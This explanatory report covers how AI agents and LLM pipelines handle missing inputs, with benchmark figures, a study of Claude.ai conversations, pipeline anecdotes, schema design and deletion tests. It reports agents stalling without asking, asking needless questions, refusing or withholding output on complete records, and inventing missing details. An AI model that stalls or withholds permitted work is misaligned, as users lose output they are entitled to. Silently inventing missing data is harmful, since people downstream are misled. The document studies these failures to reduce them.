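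Real people can be less helpful than simulated users. Nineteen participants played the operator in 79 sessions. When an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact that would correct it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. Tang and colleagues therefore calibrated their simulated operator to behave more like the participants. Gains measured with a perfectly informed, forthcoming user, as in *LHAW*, may be smaller when the user is a busy member of staff. In *PersonaCUABench*, 9% of the simulated user's answers contradicted the task, and runs with such an answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the rest.

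### When an unanswered question is the right outcome

In one *AM-Bench* run, the task was to set access permissions on a shared directory, but the request didn't say which permissions to set and allowed only a preliminary inspection. GLM-5.3, running in Codex, listed its tools, read the policy and wrote, "Please specify the desired permission configuration and required final action." It then stopped without changing any directory. The run counted as incomplete, but it is hard to see what the agent should have done instead. A wrong guess could have given the wrong people access to private files. The agent had looked for the answer before asking, and anyone who read its message later would know what to supply.

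An agent that stalls, stopping without asking for the missing information, is much less useful than one that asks, though it does less harm than one that deletes the wrong branch. The same model and harness had 141 runs in which the goal was missing. In 55 of them, the agent broke no rule, left the task unfinished and asked for information. In another 57, it did the same without asking. Codex-5.1-mini often stalled in OpenCode too, where 25.7% of its runs ended in an analysis, a plan or a dry run, with neither an action nor a clear question.

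A well-phrased question can also delay the work needlessly if the agent could have managed without the answer. In 35 of the 100 code-repair tasks in *LHAW*, agents reliably worked out the missing detail. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 81% of its runs across the 100 tasks, so at least 16% of its runs must have included an unnecessary question. In an unattended run, such a question can prevent the agent from producing any result, unless it can keep working while it waits, as GPT-6 Astra can in Codex.

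Stalls of this kind usually take little compute, unlike those in which a reasoning model circles around a missing premise. The median *AM-Bench* run with a missing goal used about 58,000 tokens, compared with 74,000 for a complete task, presumably because many agents stopped early. A minority kept going, however, and the tenth of runs with the highest token use took at least 289,000 tokens each, compared with 195,000 for complete tasks. Most of those runs still didn't finish the task.

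An agent that needs permission to open a protected record should ask and wait for an answer before opening it. Asking after it has opened the record achieves nothing, but *AM-Bench* counts the question as a clarification request in both cases.

A score based only on finished tasks treats the run that stopped because of the directory permissions the same as one that crashed. Developers who use such a score to train or choose agents will tend to favour agents that guess when information is missing.

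## Prompt pipelines: failures in real use and tests of remedies

Researchers deliberately remove inputs from the prompts in their experiments, so they know exactly what is missing. Companies seldom publish logs that would show how often inputs go missing by accident in a pipeline. The largest body of evidence from real use comes from people typing to a chatbot, so it covers vague requests better than prompt fields left blank.

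### Missing information in real conversations

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed a random sample of 249,834 Claude.ai conversations held between 25 April and 9 May 2026. The researchers, at Stanford University, wrote a set of questions, and Claude answered them for each conversation. Anthropic's analysis tool, Clio, gave the researchers only totals for groups of similar answers, so they never saw a conversation. One question was whether the conversation contained any *friction*, which covered misunderstandings, wrong outputs, failed attempts and loops of clarification. Others dealt with the cause of the friction and the user's response.

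Friction appeared in 49.7% of conversations. The last column below converts the published shares into shares of all conversations.

| Source of the friction | Share of conversations with friction | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The user said too little | 18.8% | 9% |
| The user said too little and the model misread the request | 42.0% | 21% |
| The model alone, for example through a hallucination | 38.6% | 19% |
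| The user had hostile intentions | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Users who said too little therefore contributed to friction in about 30% of all conversations. This figure may include conversations in which the model asked a sensible question that started a loop of clarification, so it isn't a failure rate. It also leaves out the cases that matter most for a pipeline, in which Claude guessed a missing detail and the user didn't notice, because those transcripts would show no friction.

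The labels are also hard to check. For each question, the researchers compared their own labels for ten public chatbot conversations with those of Claude Haiku 4.5. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers reworded the questions until agreement reached 100% on the sampled conversations. Because the questions were tuned on those conversations, the perfect score doesn't show how well they work on others. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026), an account of the programme that supplied the data, reports that some questions from its outside partners worked on the public conversations but produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

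Users actively tried to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction, but a nightly pipeline has no user present to do this. One common repair was to paste in text that Claude couldn't reach, such as the contents of a link. Direct repairs of all kinds had a productive outcome 61.8% of the time. Rewording a request after an image was removed worked less well and was unproductive in 40.4% of cases.

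The sample excludes Anthropic's agent products, and a person typing a vague request is a different source of error from a database that returns nothing. Illingworth (2026) offers anecdotal evidence about agents in *I Scold My AI. I Would Fail A Student For That*. After reviewing 366 personal sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, Illingworth also traced most of the friction to saying too little. In 71.8% of the moments when something went wrong, Illingworth told the agent it was wrong and left it to work out the fix.

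### Two anecdotes about pipelines

Clay, a platform sales teams use to process lists of contacts, can run a prompt on every row. In an undated forum post, *Resolving Some Inputs Missing Error in Clay Prompt Column*, a user describes a prompt with fields for first name, last name and gender. The prompt included fallback rules, such as opening with "Hello" if the gender was missing. Clay still showed the error "Some inputs are missing" and didn't run the prompt.

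The user added the sentence "Run even if some fields are missing", but it had no effect. Clay's software checked the fields before calling the model, so the model never received the sentence or the fallback rules. The user also tried creating replacement fields with IF statements. This should have given the software something to find, but the error remained, and the post doesn't establish why. The platform treated all three fields as required, although none strictly was, since a greeting can do without a name.

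The other anecdote is about a pipeline that failed to stop after an error. *When your LLM pipeline silently returns zero* (May 2026), a developer's blog post, describes the failure in Loud Camel, a tool that helps academics promote their research. One Sunday, its daily scan scored a couple of dozen items for a user and reported that none was relevant, but the model had reached its output limit and stopped mid-answer. A lenient parser, the code that turns the answer into data, rebuilt the fragment into an object with the wrong labels. The next program found no scores under the expected labels and gave every item a zero.

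The same fault appeared in a second part of the system two days later and in a third the day after that. The developer calls it a four-day silent outage. The cause was a truncated output rather than a missing input to the model, but the next program still lacked something it needed and used a default instead. A reasoning model that uses up its output allowance by repeatedly going over a missing premise could trigger the same fault.

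These single accounts by the people affected show that ordinary software, like a model, can block a run needlessly or invent a value. They can't be used to estimate how common either problem is.

### An example with 10,000 records

Mohammadi's rates for the small model llama3.1:8b, with and without the instruction to stay within the reference material, give a rough idea of what would happen if a pipeline processed 10,000 records and 200 of them lacked a field.

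| Result | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps filled by invention, out of 200 | 180 | 12 |
| Complete records with no output, out of 9,800 | 98 | 686 |
| Complete records with an unsupported addition, out of 9,800 | 2,548 | 784 |

This example is only an illustration, because it applies Mohammadi's rates to whole records, and Mohammadi measured them on parts of three-part questions about immigration, education and software. The sample was also small, so the 95% intervals for the rates with the instruction are wide. In the example, they correspond to 4 to 24 inventions and 294 to 1,176 needlessly withheld outputs.

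The instruction prevents 168 inventions and withholds 588 more outputs, or 3.5 for each invention prevented. With the hospital's staff times of 60 minutes to undo an invention and 10 to deal with a stopped run, it would save 168 hours and cost 98. The balance depends on how often fields are missing. If m is the share of incomplete records, the saving equals the cost when

0.84 × m × 60 = 0.06 × (1 − m) × 10,

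which gives m ≈ 1.2%. Here 0.84 is the fall in the rate of invention and 0.06 the rise in the rate of withholding. If fewer than about 12 records in 1,000 were incomplete, the instruction would cost more staff time than it saved on missing fields.

That calculation is biased against the instruction because it omits the third row of the table and refusals on safety or policy grounds. Mohammadi counted those refusals separately, and they fell from 12% to 2% of all parts. If the model refused complete records at the same rates, there would be 980 fewer refusals, more than offsetting the 588 extra outputs withheld. But the 12% is uncertain, with an interval from 3% to 23%, and a model might rarely refuse ordinary records.

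A better model mostly avoids the dilemma. At the rates measured for claude-haiku-4-5, the instruction would cut inventions from 142 to none without making the model withhold anything from complete records. But 30 test cases are too few to show that the true rates are zero.

### Checking fields before the call

The program that fills the template can check for blank fields without using any tokens, and ordinary code gives the same answer every time. LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, has a basic check that raises an error for "missing or invalid input variables". If the hospital's program supplies an audience but no variable named "document", the run stops before anything reaches the model.

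An empty string passes this kind of check because the program has still supplied a value for the variable "document". The software treats the template as complete, and the model receives "Summarise for ward nurses". A failed database query can easily produce an empty string, so LangChain's error does not protect against one of the most likely causes of a blank letter.

The same check can also raise a false alarm. LangChain templates mark variables with curly braces, so developers must double any brace they want to appear as text. If a prompt includes sample data in single braces, LangChain may read the data as a variable and fail because no value was supplied for it.

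A more useful check examines the field's contents. It can reject a field that holds only spaces or a placeholder such as "N/A" or "null", and a letter far shorter than any real one. It can also compare the patient number in the letter with the one in the record. The hospital could require the audience field to hold exactly one entry from a list of permitted audiences. This would block the prompt that names both ten-year-olds and cardiologists, though few remedies for missing inputs handle conflicting ones so easily.

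No study has measured how many failures such checks prevent in working pipelines. The closest evidence is from HammerBench, where a system that used a program to find empty arguments in a tool call completed more conversations than one that relied on the model to work out what to ask. Checking for blank fields is easy to justify without an experiment, but simple code will miss many of the harder cases, such as a letter missing its second page or a field that holds plausible text about the wrong subject.

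A good check also changes the value of the other remedies. Suppose it stops 190 of the 200 incomplete records. Of the ten that remain, llama3.1:8b would fill nine with invented content. Adding the instruction would prevent about eight of those, but it would still withhold the same 588 outputs. The instruction would no longer be worth using for missing fields alone. The reason to keep it would be that it prevents an unsupported addition in 1,764 complete records.

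The main drawback of checking is that a program that treats every field as required stops runs that could have gone ahead, as Clay's user found. The developer has to decide which fields the task can do without. For those, the program can insert a fixed phrase or switch to a template that doesn't mention the field. Having code choose "Hello" is safer than asking a model to choose it in every row.

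### Giving the output a place for missing values

In many pipelines, developers ask the model for output in JSON, a text format made up of named fields and values. They describe the permitted fields in a *schema*. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* describes a feature that makes the model's output match the schema, except in cases such as refusals and truncated responses. The next program can then read the output because its form is known in advance.

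A strict schema has the drawback of requiring every field, so the model returns a value for each. In one of OpenAI's examples, a weather tool needs a location and a unit, which must be "F" or "C". If the user names a city but no unit, the model still has to pick one, which is harmless. But in a hospital schema with a required field for the patient's allergies, the model would have to enter some text even if the letter was missing.

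Stricter formats can make the problem worse. Another of OpenAI's examples extracts the details of an event from the sentence "Alice and Bob are going to a science fair on Friday." The date field accepts any text, so the model can enter "Friday". If the developer required a full calendar date, which the feature supports, the model would have to supply one that the sentence doesn't contain, and the result would still pass every format check. Some versions of OpenAI's sample code for extracting data from research papers have "..." in place of the paper. A developer who ran those versions unchanged would be asking the model for a title, authors, an abstract and keywords without giving it a paper.

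OpenAI warns that the model "will always try to adhere to the provided schema", which can lead to hallucinations when the input is unrelated to the schema. The model can't leave out a field, but the developer can let the field accept either text or *null*, the JSON value for missing data. The prompt should then state when to use *null*. OpenAI suggests telling the model to return empty values, or a particular sentence, when the input doesn't suit the task.

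A null option needs testing because it is easy to write one that doesn't work. OpenAI's example of an optional unit allows the type to be text or null, but lists only "F" and "C" as permitted values. The JSON Schema standard requires a value to satisfy both rules, so null would have to be on the list too. Software that follows the standard might reject a null that OpenAI's system accepts.

A null is also ambiguous. It could mean that the letter is missing, that the letter doesn't mention allergies, or that the question doesn't apply to this patient, and a doctor needs to know which. The hospital could add a status field with values such as "complete", "letter missing" and "audiences conflict". OpenAI's models write fields in the order the schema lists them, so if the status came first, the model would have to choose one before writing the summary. That might reduce invention, but nobody seems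 to have tested it.

The evidence that a schema does harm when it gives the model no way to report missing information is stronger than the evidence that adding one helps. When charts were missing, GPT-5.2 did much worse under strict output requirements, but it still attempted an answer more than half the time under lenient ones, so allowing the model to report a gap probably won't be enough by itself. The drawbacks of allowing null are modest by comparison, as the next program has to handle it and the model may sometimes return it when the information was there.

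OpenAI's interface returns safety refusals in a separate field, so a program that checks only that field would miss a model's reply that it had no letter. The interface also marks output that stopped at the length limit. Checking for this mark before reading the scores would have caught the fault at Loud Camel.

JSON mode, an older OpenAI feature, needs an instruction to produce JSON. If the conversation doesn't include one, the model may write whitespace until it reaches its token limit. To guard against this, OpenAI returns an error when the word "JSON" doesn't appear anywhere in the prompt.

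### Telling the model whether anyone can reply

A model can't choose sensibly between asking and guessing without information about whether anyone will read the question. OpenAI recognised this by May 2024, when its *Introducing the Model Spec* listed asking clarifying questions when necessary and supporting "the different needs of interactive chat and programmatic use" as separate default behaviours. DaoCloud's *Large Language Model Spec*, a copy of the text from that period, describes a planned setting called "interactive". It would be on by default, giving a chatty style with clarifying questions, and developers could turn it off for plain output.

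By October 2025, the *Model Spec* had the model infer the setting instead. A switch would be more reliable for a pipeline, since the developer knows the setting and the model can only estimate it. Developers can get part of the benefit by stating the setting in the prompt.

For interactive settings, OpenAI (2025) says a model can ask the user for clarification, state its assumptions, make an informed guess or take a cautious action, suggest what further information would help, or combine these. The model should look for the answer in the context or in outside sources before it asks. It should normally make an attempt unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm or the task is too unclear.

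One of OpenAI's examples shows that the right response depends on who reads it. A developer sets the model up to check JSON, and the user writes only "Hi!" OpenAI wants the model to greet the user and invite them to paste the JSON. It marks "I don't see any JSON to validate" as a violation, because the user may not know about the developer's instruction and would find the reply confusing. In a nightly pipeline, that blunt reply would be more useful, because someone searching the logs would learn what was missing. The invitation could be recorded as the result of a check that never took place.

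A conflict between the developer's instructions and the user's raises the same issue. When a developer allows only metric units and the user asks for a distance in miles, OpenAI wants the model to mention briefly that it can't use miles and then answer in kilometres. The explanation helps a person, but a program expecting a number would have trouble parsing it, so a pipeline needs a separate field for such remarks.

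OpenAI also ranks the possible answers to a question the model is unsure about. From best to worst, they are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. An invented discharge letter would come last, two places below an empty result. However, this ranking comes from the guidance on uncertainty, and a pipeline that counts only completed outputs would score the invented letter above the empty result. OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026, so the 2025 wording is no longer its latest guidance.

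For the hospital, the sentence "Nobody can reply" would be incomplete because it rules out asking a question without saying what to do instead. A model might take it as a reason to be helpful and guess more. A better instruction would add that the model should return "letter missing" if there is no letter, and write for ward nurses if the audience is unclear. The developer would then have chosen each fallback in advance, after weighing the harm a wrong guess could do.

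The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Models respond to such information. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer questions when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was busy. But even the better models in HammerBench filled some gaps despite instructions to leave them empty. The sentence adds only a few tokens, but its effect may differ between harnesses.

### Optimising which requirements the prompt states

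Every instruction added to handle a gap makes the prompt longer, and models follow long lists of instructions less reliably. Yang and colleagues tested whether automatic prompt optimisers could better balance covering gaps against keeping prompts short. They ran 60 prompts, each with 19 requirements, on Llama 3.3 70B, which they chose because it follows instructions less well than larger models. Each optimiser worked from 30 example inputs per task, and those that tested prompts on the model could try nine. The researchers scored the results on separate inputs, counting all 20 requirements for the task whether or not the prompt stated them.

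Two of the optimisers already existed. OpenAI's optimiser rewrites a prompt without running it. COPRO, from the DSPy toolkit, repeatedly proposes new prompts and keeps the ones that score well. In this case, the scores came from a model that rated each output from 1 to 10.

The researchers built two others that received a separate result for each requirement. COPRO-R is COPRO with those results in place of the general rating. The *Bayesian optimiser* leaves the wording alone and decides only which requirements to include. It represents a prompt as a list of ones and zeros, r = (r₁, …, rₙ), where 1 means that the prompt states the requirement, and looks for

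r* = arg max f(r),

the list with the highest average compliance f. Twenty requirements allow over a million combinations, so it can't try them all. After each trial, it estimates which choices tend to appear in good prompts and uses that to pick the next one.

| Prompt | Code explanation | Travel advice | Product descriptions | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% | 315 tokens |
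| OpenAI's optimiser | 77.4% | 79.8% | 84.5% | 887 tokens |
| COPRO | 80.4% | 78.5% | 86.8% | 264 tokens |
| COPRO-R | 84.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% | 279 tokens |
| Bayesian optimiser | 77.3% | 81.0% | 92.2% | 168 tokens |

COPRO-R raised compliance by an average of 5.8 percentage points and the Bayesian optimiser by 3.8. The paper's headline gain of 4.8% is the average of the two. Yang and colleagues report that the Bayesian optimiser cut tokens by 43%, and the average lengths in the table imply a slightly larger cut. The compliance gains were uneven, with less than one point for travel advice. The existing optimisers made travel advice slightly worse, and OpenAI's optimiser nearly tripled the length of the prompts.

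The method also helped with a prompt that developers had shared for building websites with a coding agent. COPRO-R raised compliance from 44.1% to 53.5%. The Bayesian optimiser raised it to 47.4% and shortened the prompt by 71.9%.

None of these tests involved missing inputs, which is a serious gap for pipelines. An optimiser keeps a rule only if it improves the score. If 2% of the hospital's records lack a letter, a random set of 30 examples has a 55% chance of containing none of them (0.98³⁰), and the rule about blank letters would then make no difference to f. The Bayesian optimiser dropped 52.8% of requirements on average, so it could easily drop that one, and the shorter prompt would look like an improvement until a record without a letter arrived.

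The developer can prevent this by adding deliberately blanked records to the examples and scoring them separately, or by locking the rule so that the optimiser can't remove it. The checkers that score each requirement take more work. Yang and colleagues validated theirs by hand, and all their experiments together took over 1.5 million model calls. A hospital with one template and a few rules could probably do as well by editing the prompt and testing it.

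### Deletion tests at every model change

Developers can turn the experiments that remove information from prompts into a routine test. They take some complete records and make altered copies of each, with one field left blank, replaced by "N/A", or filled with two incompatible values. They then run the pipeline on the originals and the copies, and a program compares each result with the one they want. Yang and colleagues advise developers to keep testing every requirement, and this test extends that advice to the rare inputs that ordinary samples leave out.

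The test needs complete records as well as altered ones, because otherwise a model that always returned "letter missing" would pass. It can be small. If a new model invented a letter in 6% of blank cases, 50 blank records would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one invention (1 − 0.94⁵⁰). If it withheld output from 7% of complete records, 50 complete records would give a 97% chance of seeing that failure at least once. With three alterations to each of two fields, plus the complete records, the hospital would need 350 runs, a small addition to a pipeline that processes 10,000 records.

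Those figures hold only if the runs are independent, and Mohammadi's results suggest they may not be. Developers often set a model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses each token, to zero, hoping for repeatable results. In Mohammadi's early runs at that setting, nine out of ten attempts at one case on a single day gave the same verdict, but three more attempts six days later all gave the opposite one. Repeating a test many times in one afternoon can therefore give false confidence. It is better to spread the runs over several days and repeat the test on a schedule, even when the developer has changed nothing.

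The results also depend on the scoring method. Mohammadi labelled 30 parts of answers by hand and agreed with the judge model on 28. When a category was added for correct answers with an unsupported claim attached, agreement on a new sample fell to 18. For both Mohammadi and the judge, answers were easy to distinguish from non-answers, but faithful answers were hard to distinguish from slightly exaggerated ones. Under the default prompt, changing the judge removed one model's apparent advantage over the other.

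Deletion tests mostly avoid this problem. The developer knows that the letter is missing, so a program can look for the agreed status value and treat any summary as a failure. For conflicting values, the developer needs to decide in advance which result is acceptable, and the test should include both orders because position can affect which value a model follows. It should also include partial deletions, such as a letter cut off halfway, although a model can't always be expected to detect a cut when the remaining text looks complete.

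No one has directly measured how many failures in live pipelines these tests prevent. The argument for them is that updates can change how a model handles unstated requirements, ordinary samples contain few incomplete records, and the tests take little effort. They can also cover the software that processes the model's output. The developer of Loud Camel recommends tests that pass truncated output to the parser and check that it never returns an object of the wrong shape. A second test should check that the program that reads the scores reports an unexpected shape before it falls back on zero. Both tests run in milliseconds without calling a model, and the developer says they would have caught all three faults before a user saw an empty scan.
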